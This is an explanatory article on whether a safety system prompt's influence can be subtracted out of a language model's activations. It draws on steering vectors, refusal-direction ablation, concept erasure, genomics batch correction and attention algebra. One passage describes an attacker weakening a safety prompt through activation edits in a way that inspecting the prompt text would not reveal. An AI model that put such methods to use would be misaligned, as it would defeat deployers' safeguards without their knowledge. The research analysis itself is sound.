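# Can the influence of safety system prompts be subtracted out of activations?

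## What would it mean to subtract a safety prompt from a model's activations?

A system prompt is text that a developer or deployer places before a user's messages to set how a language model behaves. A short one might read, "You are a support assistant for a bank. Answer briefly." A safety prompt is a system prompt, or a passage within one, that tells the model to avoid or refuse harmful content. Mistral's documentation page *Safe Prompt* gives a four-sentence example that includes the line "Avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content." Mistral now marks this prompt as deprecated and points developers to separate moderation tools. Prompts in large consumer products are much longer. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has passages on weapons, illegal drugs, malicious code and child safety among many paragraphs about tone, formatting and the company's products.

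Safety prompts are easy to add, and they work to a degree. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, tested three of them on eight small open models. Openchat-3.5 complied with 67% of harmful requests without a system prompt and 12% with the safety prompt that Meta wrote for its LLaMA-2 models. LLaMA-2's own chat version, which had heavy safety training, complied with none with or without the prompt. Undoing a safety prompt therefore returns a model to how it would behave without the prompt, and a well-trained model may still refuse.

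Subtracting a safety prompt would mean leaving its text in place and doing arithmetic on the numbers inside the model to try to get the same effect as deleting the text.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, used 1,600 numbers per token. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it, so each token carries a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the total after layer ℓ as

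h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added),

where h_0 is the token's starting vector. The activations of a model are these vectors, one for each token at each layer.

The updates come from two kinds of component. A multi-layer perceptron transforms each token's vector separately, and attention moves information between tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how an attention head at a given token assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, gathers information from them according to those weights, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. Information therefore flows only forwards through the text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this design as standard, used in OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models. Because a system prompt comes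 first, it can influence every later token through attention.

### The prompt shift and the additive hypothesis

Suppose a researcher runs a model twice on the same request x, once with a system prompt p in front of it and once without. The researcher picks one layer and one token of the request and compares the activations from the two runs. The difference is the prompt shift:

D(x,p) = h(x,p) − h(x,none).

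"None" clearly means no system prompt when the safety prompt is short and stands alone, but when the safety text is a passage in a long product prompt, "none" could also mean the same prompt with that passage removed. The two baselines give different activation shifts, and only the second isolates the safety passage.

The additive hypothesis is that D(x,p) is one vector v for every request x. The vector may differ between prompts, between layers and between token positions, but it must not change with the request. If the hypothesis holds, the rest is one line of algebra:

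h(x,p) − v = h(x,none).

In a toy model with two numbers per token, a request about baking bread has the activation (2, 1) without the safety prompt and (5, 1) with it. A request about picking locks has (−1, 4) without the prompt and (2, 4) with it. The prompt shifts both by (3, 0), so subtracting (3, 0) restores the original activations. A third request moves from (6, 2) to (7, 4), a shift of (1, 2), so subtracting (3, 0) gives (4, 4) instead of the original (6, 2).

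Any set of prompt shifts splits into an average and a remainder in this way:

D(x,p) = v̄(p) + r(x,p),

where v̄ is the mean shift over a set of requests and r averages to zero over that set. The remainder r is the interaction, the part of the shift that depends on the request, and the additive hypothesis amounts to the claim that r is zero. The average exists for every prompt, however badly the hypothesis fails, so a researcher who has computed v̄ has not yet learned anything about whether subtracting it would work. What matters is the size of r, and whether the model's later layers are sensitive to it.

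Even when r is zero, subtracting v at one layer may not cancel the prompt's effect. It corrects the request's tokens at that layer, but the prompt's own tokens are still in the context, and attention in later layers can draw on them again. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) found the same gap when swapping one prompt's effect for another's. They inserted the exact activation that a second prompt would have produced at one layer and one token, and note that this still differs from running the model under the second prompt because the surrounding context belongs to the first. Full cancellation would require the additive hypothesis to hold everywhere the prompt makes a difference.

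### Where the idea of adding and subtracting vectors comes from

A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. Earlier research had found that arithmetic on word vectors could solve some analogies, and that moving an image generator's internal variables along a certain direction produced smiles. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to language models in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* and called it activation addition. They ran a model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", took the difference between the two sets of activations, and added a multiple of it while the model was processing other text. At the best setting, a similar vector for weddings made GPT-2 XL bring up weddings in more than 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% without it.

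A single pair of words gives a noisy estimate, so researchers now more often use the difference in means, which is the average activation on one set of inputs minus the average on another. When the two sets contain the same requests with and without an instruction, this difference is the average prompt shift v̄. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) computed it for instructions such as "answer in JSON format" and used it to steer four models on requests that lacked the instruction. The models met the format about 10% of the time without steering and about 30% with it. With the instruction written in the prompt and no steering, they met it 60% to 90% of the time. The average shift evidently reproduces only part of the instruction's effect, at least when applied at a single layer. However, these instructions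 were harmless formatting rules, and adding an instruction's effect is a different test from removing it.

### Subtracting, ablating and mapping

Papers on steering use several operations that look alike and have different consequences for a prompt.

Subtracting a fixed vector v from every activation h moves them all by the same amount, so the distances between requests don't change. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Representation Surgery* that this is the smallest affine change that makes the averages of two groups of activations equal, which is a good theoretical reason to use it. They also point out that it doesn't change the covariance, which describes how widely the activations spread and how their dimensions vary together. If a prompt stretches or rotates the distribution of activations as well as shifting it, subtracting a fixed vector can undo only the shift.

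Directional ablation sets the component of each activation along one direction to zero. For a direction r the formula is

h' = h − (h·r / ‖r‖²) r.

The amount that ablation removes depends on the activation. In the toy model, ablating the first dimension turns the prompted activations (5, 1) and (2, 4) into (0, 1) and (0, 4). Without the prompt, the activations were (2, 1) and (−1, 4), so ablation restores neither, and it also erases the difference between them in the first dimension. The best-known use of ablation is on the refusal direction, the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, which influences whether many chat models refuse.

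Setting the component to zero is also an odd choice. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that typical activations often lie far from zero and that a zero component need not mean that a behaviour is absent. They propose setting the component to its average on a reference group instead. On Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, plain ablation produced gibberish, while their corrected version produced coherent text. In the toy model, the unprompted average of the first dimension is 0.5, so the correction would give (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 4), which is right on average but wrong for each request.

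An affine map, h' = Wh + b, multiplies the activation by a matrix W and then adds a vector b. It can rotate, stretch and mix dimensions. Plain subtraction is the special case where W is the identity matrix and b = −v, and ablation, with or without the correction by Marshall and colleagues, is another special case. The published terms for these operations sometimes overlap. For format instructions, Stolfo and colleagues describe their method as adding a steering vector, but they choose the vector's length for each input so that the activation's component along the instruction's direction equals a preset average. Algebraically, this replaces the component rather than adding a fixed vector.

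Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that a fixed vector accounted for the largest share of the change between two prompts, but that an affine map was the simplest kind of transformation that nearly recovered how the second prompt arranged the inputs relative to one another. This is evidence that prompts act in a fairly simple way, but also evidence against the idea that subtracting one vector would undo them. If the correction can vary freely with the request, an exact one always exists, because it is just D(x,p). However, computing it exactly requires running the model without the prompt, which makes the subtraction unnecessary.

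### What would count as success

The strictest standard requires that, for every request, the activations after subtraction equal those the model would have had without the prompt. If they match throughout the model, every weaker standard is met too. In practice the match will be approximate, and the size of the error is a poor guide to its effect, because a small error in a direction that later layers use can change the output more than a large error in another direction.

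A looser standard is that the model answers, refuses and phrases things as it would without the prompt, on both harmless and harmful requests, whatever its activations look like. Harmless requests matter because safety prompts change those answers too. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, the LLaMA-2 prompt raised that model's refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) describes one fine-grained way to compare outputs, which is to record the probability a model assigns to each of many responses and track how those probabilities change with the prompt. The paper calls this change "prompt shift", but it is a change in outputs and a different quantity from D.

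The weakest standard, and the easiest to measure, is matching the unprompted model's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests. A subtraction can meet this standard and still fail the other two. Suppose the unprompted model answers 30 of 100 harmful requests, and the prompted model, after the subtraction, answers 30 of the other 70. Both refuse 70% of the requests, but their decisions differ on 60 of them.

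*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared subtracting the refusal direction with ablating it. Both methods lowered refusal by similar amounts, but subtraction made the models noticeably worse at predicting harmless text, a difference that measuring refusal alone would have missed.

The measured refusal rate also depends on the grader. A check for phrases such as "I cannot" would presumably count gibberish as an answer, while a classifier that treats every safe response as a refusal might count it as a refusal. An intervention may also lower the refusal rate without removing the prompt's effect, because a vector that suppresses refusal in general will make the model refuse less with or without the prompt. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that successful steering is evidence of causal influence but does not by itself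 explain the mechanism, since the intervention may work through unintended pathways. A fall in the refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that someone has subtracted a prompt, unless the model's other behaviour has also returned to what it was without the prompt.

### Who has a stake in the answer

An attacker who can edit activations could use a working subtraction to weaken a safety prompt without changing its text, so inspecting the text would not reveal the attack. Deployers might also weaken a safety prompt by accident when they steer a model for other reasons. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) describes steering as attractive for ordinary products because an operator can switch it on and off and adjust it for each request, for instance to personalise answers. Some developers also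 steer models to follow instructions more closely, though *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) warns that too much of this steering degrades the text. If a safety prompt acts largely as a fixed vector, a steering vector meant for tone or style could point partly against it and cancel some of its effect. Researchers may want to remove the prompt's shift deliberately, for example so that a classifier trained to read the topic or harmfulness of a request from activations gives the same reading whichever system prompt comes first.

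## When can an unwanted shift be subtracted from data at all?

Biologists have worked on a version of this problem for about twenty years. A laboratory that measures the activity of thousands of genes rarely processes all its samples at once. It might run some in March and others in June, with a different technician and a new lot of chemicals. Differences between the two sets of readings that arise from the processing rather than the tissue are called batch effects. Leek, Scharpf and colleagues warned in *Tackling the widespread and critical impact of batch effects in high-throughput data* that batch effects become a major problem when they correlate with the outcome under study, because they then lead to wrong conclusions.

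The problem carries over to prompts fairly directly. Each request corresponds to a sample, each number in an activation to a gene, and the presence or absence of the safety prompt to the batch. The biology corresponds to what the model would represent about the request with or without the safety prompt, including whether the request is harmful. The aim in both fields is to remove the batch effect without changing the biology.

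### The shift-and-scale model

ComBat, which Johnson, Li and Rabinovic introduced in 2007, is one of the most common correction methods. Many earlier methods needed more than 25 samples per batch, according to Boston University's *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data*, and most studies had far fewer. Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies*, write ComBat's model as

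Y_ijg = α_g + X_ij β_g + γ_ig + δ_ig ε_ijg.

Y_ijg is the reading for gene g in sample j of batch i. The term α_g is the gene's overall level, and X_ij β_g is the effect of known conditions, such as whether the patient was ill. The batch adds γ_ig to each of its samples and multiplies the leftover variation ε_ijg by δ_ig.

*ComBat‐Predict Enhances Generalizability of Neuroimaging Models to New Sites*, which applies the method to brain scans from different sites, sets out the correction in steps. The analyst first subtracts the estimated level and the known conditions, then divides by the gene's standard deviation σ_g. The result, Z_ijg, has mean γ_ig and standard deviation δ_ig within each batch. A handful of samples gives a noisy estimate of these for any one gene, so ComBat pulls each gene's estimate towards the average over all genes in the batch. The last step removes the shift and the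 scaling and puts the biology back:

corrected Y_ijg = (σ_g / δ_ig)(Z_ijg − γ_ig) + α_g + X_ij β_g.

Zhang and colleagues added two variants of ComBat that suit the prompt problem better than the original. One corrects only the mean, which assumes that δ_ig is 1 for every batch and is equivalent to the additive hypothesis. The other adjusts the other batches to match a reference batch, which it leaves unchanged. For prompts, the reference would be the unprompted activations. Ordinary ComBat would alter these too, because it moves every batch to a common average.

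They also provide tests of whether batches differ in variance, skewness or kurtosis (the weight of a distribution's tails), so an analyst can check whether correcting the mean is enough. But none of these versions lets γ_ig depend on X_ij, so the batch must add the same amount to a sick patient's sample as to a healthy one's.

### A prompt that acts more strongly on harmful requests

Suppose one number per request measures how close the model is to refusing. The values below are invented.

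| Request | Without prompt | With prompt | Shift | After subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 4 | 9 | 5 | 6 |

The mean shift is 3, and subtracting it leaves −1 and 6 instead of 1 and 4. The prompt widened the gap between the two requests from 3 to 7, and subtracting the same number from both cannot change that gap. Better measurement would not help, because both shifts are exact and 3 is already the single number that minimises the squared error.

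Whether this error changes the model's behaviour depends on its refusal threshold. If the model refuses anything that scores above 5, it answers the harmful request without the prompt (4), refuses it with the prompt (9), and still refuses it after the subtraction (6). If the threshold is 7, the subtraction restores the original decisions on both requests, even though both scores are still wrong.

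Allowing a change of scale works better here. The prompted scores equal 7/3 times the unprompted scores minus 1/3, and reversing that formula returns exactly 1 and 4. But a straight line passes through any two points, so testing the formula would require a third request.

Evidence from genomics is mixed on whether a more flexible correction works better. *Confounder-Aware Feature Correction for Single-Cell Batch Integration* (McCarter, 2026) compared a correction that shifts and scales each gene separately with a full affine map, which can also mix genes. The score combined how well each method removed batch differences with how well it preserved biology. On an atlas of human organs, the affine map scored 0.702 and the simpler correction 0.516, but on a mouse pancreas atlas the affine map scored 0.670 and the simpler correction 0.781. A full affine map on GPT-2 XL's 1,600-number activations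 would have more than 2.5 million parameters, so estimating it would take a great deal of data.

McCarter objects to going further and fitting a separate correction for each cell type. If a batch effect acts differently on different types, McCarter argues, no correction makes the batches comparable, and the analyst should decline to combine them. An affine map also moves different cell types by different amounts, but those amounts are calculated from the measurements alone, so the analyst doesn't need to know the type. The same distinction applies to the interaction between prompt and request in a prompt shift. If the prompt stretches activations in a regular way, one formula can undo the shift even for untested requests. Without such a pattern, an exact correction has to be made separately for each request.

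### Confounding

If an experimenter has seen only harmful requests with the prompt and only harmless ones without it, the estimated shift is 9 − 1 = 8. The prompt's effect on harmful requests accounts for 5 of this, and the difference between harmful and harmless requests without the prompt accounts for the other 3. Statisticians call this mixing of two causes confounding.

Subtracting 8 lowers the harmful request's score from 9 to 1, the harmless request's score without the prompt. The model would probably answer the harmful request, and an experimenter counting refusals would record a success, although the correct score was 4. The opposite confounding is just as misleading. If only harmless requests come with the prompt and only harmful ones come without it, the estimated shift is 2 − 4 = −2, and subtracting it raises both prompted scores further.

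The problem is usually milder in real data, where both batches contain both kinds of request but in different proportions. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, studied two common ways of handling it. The simpler one subtracts each batch's average from its samples. If one batch has more sick patients, its average includes some of the effect of the illness, so subtracting it removes part of what the study was looking for.

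The other way is to estimate the batch effect and the group difference together and remove only the batch effect. This avoids the bias, but Nygaard and colleagues showed that it creates false confidence. The estimated batch effect is never exactly right, and its error shifts every sample in the batch the same way. When the groups are spread unevenly over the batches, the error shifts one group more than the other. A later analysis that treats the corrected data as clean does not account for this error.

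They gave a formula for the damage. With n_iA and n_iB samples of groups A and B in batch i, the precision of the comparison depends on

ν = Σ_i 1 / (1/n_iA + 1/n_iB),

whereas an analyst who ignores the batches will assume

ν_0 = 1 / (1/n_A + 1/n_B),

where n_A and n_B are the group totals. Take twelve samples in two batches, with one A and five B in the first and five A and one B in the second. Then ν is 5/3 and ν_0 is 3, so the twelve samples are worth fewer than seven. The ratio is the same for 1,200 samples in the same proportions, which means that collecting more data does not cure the problem.

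Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed a study that compared a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version, in which several batches contained only one of the two drugs. After a ComBat correction that preserved treatment differences, 2,011 genes appeared to respond differently to the two drugs. When they included batch in the statistical model instead of correcting the data first, only 11 did. In a second, more balanced dataset, the count was 1,003 genes with ComBat and 377 with batch in the model. They mainly advised spreading the groups evenly over the batches from the start.

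Correction can also weaken real effects when they are confounded with the batch, though sometimes only modestly. *Benchmarking batch-effect correction in clinical bead-based multiplex immunoassays* (2026) added a known effect to simulated immune-protein data. Correction shrank the effect by at most 5% when it was independent of the batch, and by 16% to 22% when the two were strongly confounded and the correction did not account for the effect.

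For prompts, subtraction can go wrong when the prompted and unprompted activations come from different sources. If a researcher took prompted activations from logs of attempted attacks and unprompted ones from ordinary conversations, the difference in means would be partly a refusal direction, and subtracting it could lower refusals in general.

### When the shift overlaps with the signal

Samples often lack biological labels, and the mix of cell types can differ between batches. Mutual-nearest-neighbour correction handles this by pairing cells from two batches when each is among the other's nearest neighbours across batches. The difference between the cells in a pair is an estimate of the batch effect. Each cell then receives a correction averaged from nearby pairs, so the correction can vary smoothly across the data.

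According to *A benchmark of batch-effect correction methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, the method requires that the batches share at least one cell type and that the batch effect be smaller than the biological differences and orthogonal (at right angles) to them. The benchmark adds that the assumptions about size and direction may not always hold.

The refusal scores are an example of what goes wrong when the shift is in the same direction as the signal. Without the prompt, the harmless request scores 1 and the harmful one 4. With the prompt, they score 2 and 9. The two harmless scores are each other's nearest neighbours across the two sets, so they form a pair. The harmful scores do not, because 9 is nearest to 4 but 4 is nearer to 2 than to 9. The only pair therefore gives a correction of 1, and subtracting it from both prompted scores returns the harmless request to 1 but leaves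 the harmful one at 8 instead of 4.

The matching would have worked if the prompt had instead moved both requests by the same amount, and not too far, along a second axis unrelated to harmfulness. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a randomly chosen direction is nearly orthogonal to any small set of others, so biologists can reasonably hope that a technical artefact will be too. But people write safety prompts to change how the model treats harmful requests, so there is good reason to expect the resulting shift to overlap with the model's representation of harm.

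McCarter's further objection to matching is that the data cannot show whether a pair shares a biological state or is merely the closest match available.

### Running the same request twice

With language models, matching is unnecessary because a researcher can run the same requests with and without the prompt. Both batches then contain the same mix of harmful and harmless requests, so the difference between the two kinds of request cannot contribute to the estimated shift.

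Biologists approximate this with control samples. *A transcriptome-based classifier to identify developmental toxicants by stem cell testing* describes subtracting the gene readings of untreated samples from those of matched treated samples in the same experiment. *Condition‐Associated Pattern Extraction and Recovery From Multi‐Condition Single‐Cell RNA‐seq Data With CAPER* describes CellANOVA, which estimates batch effects from control samples, such as those from healthy people, and removes those effects from all the samples. McCarter points out that large collections assembled from independent experiments usually have no common controls. Even a well-matched control is a different sample, because sequencing a cell normally destroys it before it can be measured in a second batch.

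With unpaired data, a correction can look perfect and be wrong for every sample. If a prompt moves the harmless request from 1 to 7 and leaves the harmful one at 4, the mean shift is again 3. Subtracting it puts the harmless request at 4 and the harmful one at 1. These are the same two scores as without the prompt, but the requests have swapped places. A researcher with paired runs would see the swap, but a biologist comparing the two batches as groups could not, because the sets of scores are identical.

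Pairing requires the same text in both runs, but the two versions usually diverge once the model begins to answer. To compare activations during the answer, the researcher has to feed both runs the same words. Pairing also doesn't remove the interaction. In the first example, nine harmless requests and one harmful one would give a mean shift of 1.4, and equal numbers would give 3. Each average is correct for its set of requests but doesn't match the prompt's effect on any single request.

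### Over-correction

A correction can also remove differences that the batch did not cause. Antonsson and Melsted (2025) tested for this in *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses*. They randomly labelled cells in single-cell datasets as batch A or batch B, then ran eight popular correction methods. Since there was no batch effect, a good method should have changed almost nothing.

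Most of the methods altered the data a lot. In one set of human blood cells, 150 to 180 genes differed between two cell types in the uncorrected data, depending on the statistical model. After correction with mutual nearest neighbours or Seurat, another widely used tool, more than 800 genes differed. ComBat altered the data less than most, although Antonsson and Melsted note that newer methods had removed real batch effects better. They recommended only Harmony, which makes smaller corrections where the batches are already well mixed.

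Harmony did less well in a different test. *scCobra allows contrastive cell embedding learning with domain adaptation* measured over-correction on immune cells, some of which had undergone a perturbation whose effect a correction should preserve. Harmony and Seurat both scored above 0.35, where higher scores mean more over-correction, while the paper's own method scored 0.038. Scanorama scored a perfect 0 but failed to bring cells of the same type together. A method that left the data unchanged would also avoid over-correction, so the score is informative only alongside a measure of how much of the batch effect the method removed.

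The placebo test would be easy to run on prompts. A researcher would randomly split unprompted requests into two halves, estimate a "shift" between them, subtract it from one half, and check that the model behaves as before. With enough requests, a plain difference in means should pass, because chance differences between the halves shrink as the sample grows. Flexible corrections would need the test more because they have more ways to fit noise.

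### Hiding the prompt and undoing it

Other researchers have studied how to remove a concept from activations so that a classifier cannot find it. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved when this succeeds for linear classifiers, which predict from a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. Suppose the concept is whether a safety prompt is present. Some linear classifier can do better than always giving the same answer if and only if the average activation with the prompt differs from the average without it. (Performance here means a convex loss, such as the one that logistic regression minimises.) LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the affine map that makes the averages equal with the smallest mean squared change to the activations.

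Subtracting the mean shift from the prompted runs also makes the averages equal. In the refusal example, the prompted scores become −1 and 6, which average 2.5, as do the unprompted scores of 1 and 4. A logistic regression trained on these four scores would learn nothing about which came from prompted runs. But the prompted scores are now each 3.5 from the average and the unprompted scores are each 1.5 from it, so a classifier that used this distance would identify the prompted runs every time. Later layers of a language model are not linear, so they could respond to such a difference.

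Hiding the prompt also differs from undoing it because erasure only has to make the two groups hard to tell apart, wherever they end up. LEACE applies the same map to every activation, prompted or not, so it generally changes the unprompted ones too. With a single number per request, it would set all four scores to their average, 4. That hides the prompt completely, but it also erases the difference between a harmless request and a harmful one. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, LEACE would leave most of them nearly unchanged, but it doesn't guarantee that a request returns to its earlier activation or the model to its earlier behaviour.

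Erasure may be enough for a researcher who wants a linear classifier to ignore the system prompt, but an attacker needs the model to act as if the prompt were gone.

### Mean subtraction in language models

Subtracting an average already works for some purposes in language models. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, applied it to output scores. When a model classifies text, the wording of the prompt and the examples in it can bias the model towards one label whatever the text says. Batch Calibration runs a set of inputs through the model, averages the score for each label, and subtracts that average from every input's scores:

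calibrated score(y | x) = score(y | x) − average score(y),

where x is the input, y is a label and the scores are log-probabilities. Over 13 tasks, each with one worked example per label in the prompt, it raised the average accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 66.2% to 74.4% and that of the larger PaLM 2-L from 75.2% to 81.1%. The gains were not uniform. On a task of spotting duplicate questions, PaLM 2-L fell from 82.6% to 79.6%.

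Zhou and colleagues also showed how much the choice of inputs matters. An older method estimates the bias from a single supposedly neutral input, "N/A". On a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question, correcting for this estimate cut PaLM 2-S's accuracy from 81.2% to 56.9%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model treated an "N/A" sentence as the answer to an "N/A" question, so the neutral input had a bias of its own. An estimate of a prompt's shift from one bland request could be wrong for the same reason.

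Batch Calibration solves an easier problem than subtracting a safety prompt's influence from activations. It adjusts the final scores, so its errors can't affect later layers, and it only needs to give the correct label the highest score, not recover what the model would have output without the prompt. It also depends on a reasonable mix of inputs. If 90 of 100 reviews in a batch are positive, the average score should favor "positive", and subtracting that average removes real information.

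In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang (2026) tested subtraction on internal vectors called text embeddings. An embedding model turns a sentence into one such vector, which programs use for search and classification. The researchers found that in many models, the embeddings share a large average vector μ that hardly changes with the language or the prompt. They compared subtracting μ with removing each embedding's component along μ (directional ablation), rescaling the result to length 1 in both cases. Ablation clearly improved classification in 29 of 38 models and clearly harmed it in none, though the researchers had deliberately added models with a large μ, where they expected the correction to help.

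Ablation beat subtraction in 35 of the 38 models on search tasks and in 23 on classification. Ren and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimate of μ. Subtraction requires both the direction and the length of μ, while ablation requires only the direction, so an error in the length doesn't affect it. For a safety prompt, ablation has the drawback of also erasing any differences between requests along the prompt's direction.

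Ren and colleagues also tried stronger corrections on five models. Removing one direction changed average scores by −0.05 to +0.69 percentage points. Full whitening, which centres the embeddings and rescales them to vary equally in every direction, lowered all five models' scores, by 0.64 to 5.18 points. The model with the largest μ lost the most, although removing only the average direction had raised its score by 0.62 points. Whitening equalises all variation, including variation that carries meaning, and the classification and search tasks evidently relied on some of what it flattened.

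## How does a system prompt act on the text that follows it?

A system prompt can affect later tokens only through attention, so the prompt shift begins in the attention heads. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. For a single head, an exact formula gives the effect of putting a prompt before a request.

### One attention head

From each token's activation, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the current token, the head compares that token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens. This gives every token j a score s_j, and the head outputs a weighted average of the values v_j:

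output = Σ_j exp(s_j) v_j / Σ_j exp(s_j).

Both sums split into a part from the prompt's tokens and a part from the content, meaning everything after the prompt. Let P be the weighted average of the values over the prompt alone, and C the same average over the content alone. Then

output = (1 − w) C + w P,

where w is the prompt's part of the bottom sum divided by the whole sum. In other words, w is the share of attention that the current token gives to the prompt. Without the prompt the head would output C, so the prompt shifts its output by

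w (P − C).

He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, derived this split for prefix tuning, which trains extra keys and values and inserts them before the text at every layer, leaving the model's weights unchanged. They contrasted prefix tuning with adapters, small added modules whose output the model adds directly to its own. They called prefix tuning "gated additive composition" because w controls how much of P is added.

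The algebra is the same when the extra keys and values come from a written prompt. But it assumes that the content tokens enter the layer with the same activations whether or not the prompt is there. That holds in the first layer and generally fails after it. (Even the first layer can be an exception. GPT-2 numbers positions from the start of the text, so a prompt slightly changes the vector of every token after it.)

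Suppose the head outputs a single number, which would be C = 2 if it attended only to the other text and P = 10 if it attended only to the prompt. A token that gives the prompt a tenth of its attention gets an output of 2.8, a shift of 0.8 from C. A token that gives it half gets 6, a shift of 4. Subtracting the mean shift of 2.4 leaves 0.4 and 3.6, but both outputs should be 2. The errors are −1.6 and +1.6, each twice the size of the smaller shift.

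The share w depends on how well the current token's query matches the prompt's keys compared with the content's keys. *Prefix Propagation* (2023), which derives the same split, writes the share as a function of the content. The share also depends on the content's length, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that a prefix can dominate a short input and have little influence on a long one. If every token had the same score, a 50-token prompt would get half of a token's attention when there are 50 tokens of content, and a tenth when there are 450. The two tokens in the example could therefore come from the beginning and end of one conversation.

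Even if w were the same for every token, the shift would still vary because it also depends on C. With w = 0.3 and P = 10, a token with C = 2 shifts by 2.4 and a token with C = 6 shifts by 1.2. The prompt moves both outputs towards 10 and narrows the gap between them from 4 to 2.8. This is an affine map, and undoing it means subtracting wP and then dividing by 1 − w. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's finding that an affine map describes the change between two prompts better than a fixed vector is consistent with this, although other mechanisms could produce the same result. Subtracting one vector works well only if w is nearly the same for all tokens and their values of C are much closer to each other than to P.

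### What a prompt cannot change within a layer

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) uses the same split to prove a limit on prefixes. A prefix reduces the attention to all content tokens by the same proportion, so it can't change which of them gets the most. In the paper's example, if "tomato" attends most to "salad", no prefix can change that in the same layer. With a prefix of one token, P is that token's value, which is constant, so the prefix pulls every output towards the same point and the content affects only how far the output moves.

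A longer prefix lets P vary more between queries, because P is an average over several values and each query can weight them differently. The possible outputs span at most as many dimensions as the prefix has tokens, which hardly restricts a safety prompt of a paragraph or more. A head in GPT-2 XL outputs 64 numbers, so 64 prompt tokens could in principle push its output in any direction.

In practice, Petrov and colleagues found much less variety in the trained prefixes they examined. Attention divided among the prefix positions in nearly the same way across inputs, so P barely changed. That would help subtraction. But they suspect it comes from training, which has to make each prefix vector both attract attention and set the direction of the push. The words of an ordinary system prompt aren't optimised this way, so the finding may not carry over to written prompts.

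A push this restricted can still change behaviour completely. The researchers trained a one-layer model to sort lists of digits in ascending or descending order, or to add one or two to each digit. Nothing in the input indicated which of the four tasks to do, so the model got each right about a quarter of the time. A trained prefix of a single vector raised accuracy on any chosen task to at least 90%. But when the model had learned only to sort in ascending order, no prefix could make it sort in descending order, though retraining all its weights raised its accuracy on that task to 85%. The researchers suggest that a prefix selects among skills the model already has. A safety prompt may do something similar in a chat model that has already learned to refuse. If so, its effect on refusal could depend on a fairly small part of the prompt shift.

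### Why it helps that the prompt comes first

Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the model processes a system prompt without any information about the request that follows. In every layer, the prompt's keys and values are therefore the same for every request, though requests can weight the values differently. These shared values are the best structural reason to expect the prompt shift to have a large component that is common across requests.

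A safety reminder placed after the user's message lacks this advantage because its tokens can attend to the request, so their keys and values vary with the request from the second layer on. Petrov and colleagues therefore say that their results may not hold for prompts that follow the content.

Having many heads may also help. A layer's total shift is a sum over its heads, each with its own w, P and C. If one head's share is unusually high for a given token and another's is unusually low, the differences may partly cancel. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, and heads that respond to the same feature of a request, such as its harmfulness, would vary together.

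### Deeper layers

After the first layer, the content tokens themselves carry some of the prompt's influence. Call the content's contribution to a later head C′ instead of C. The shift in that head's output becomes

(C′ − C) + w (P − C′).

The left bracket is the change inherited from earlier layers, and the rest comes from attending to the prompt again. A perfect correction in an earlier layer would remove the inherited change by making C′ equal to C, but the shift w (P − C) would remain.

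The inherited part can also change which content tokens attend to each other. Petrov and colleagues worked this out for two attention layers with nothing else in between. If the first layer moves token i from t_i to (1 − α_i) t_i + α_i μ, where μ is the prefix's value and α_i its share of attention, then the second layer's score between tokens i and j is proportional to

α_i α_j μᵀHμ + α_j (1 − α_i) t_iᵀHμ + α_i (1 − α_j) μᵀHt_j + (1 − α_i)(1 − α_j) t_iᵀHt_j,

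where the matrix H combines the query and key weights. Only the last term contains the original score. The two in the middle mix the prefix with one content token at a time.

An example with single numbers in place of vectors shows how much this can matter. Let H = 1 and μ = −3, and let every token give the prefix half its attention. The current token starts at 1 and can attend to token A, which starts at 1, or token B, which starts at 2. Without the prefix, the scores are 1 × 1 = 1 for A and 1 × 2 = 2 for B, so B gets more attention. With the prefix, the current token and A both move to −1, and B moves to −0.5. The scores are now 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so A gets more attention, even though the prefix pulled all three tokens towards the same value with the same weight.

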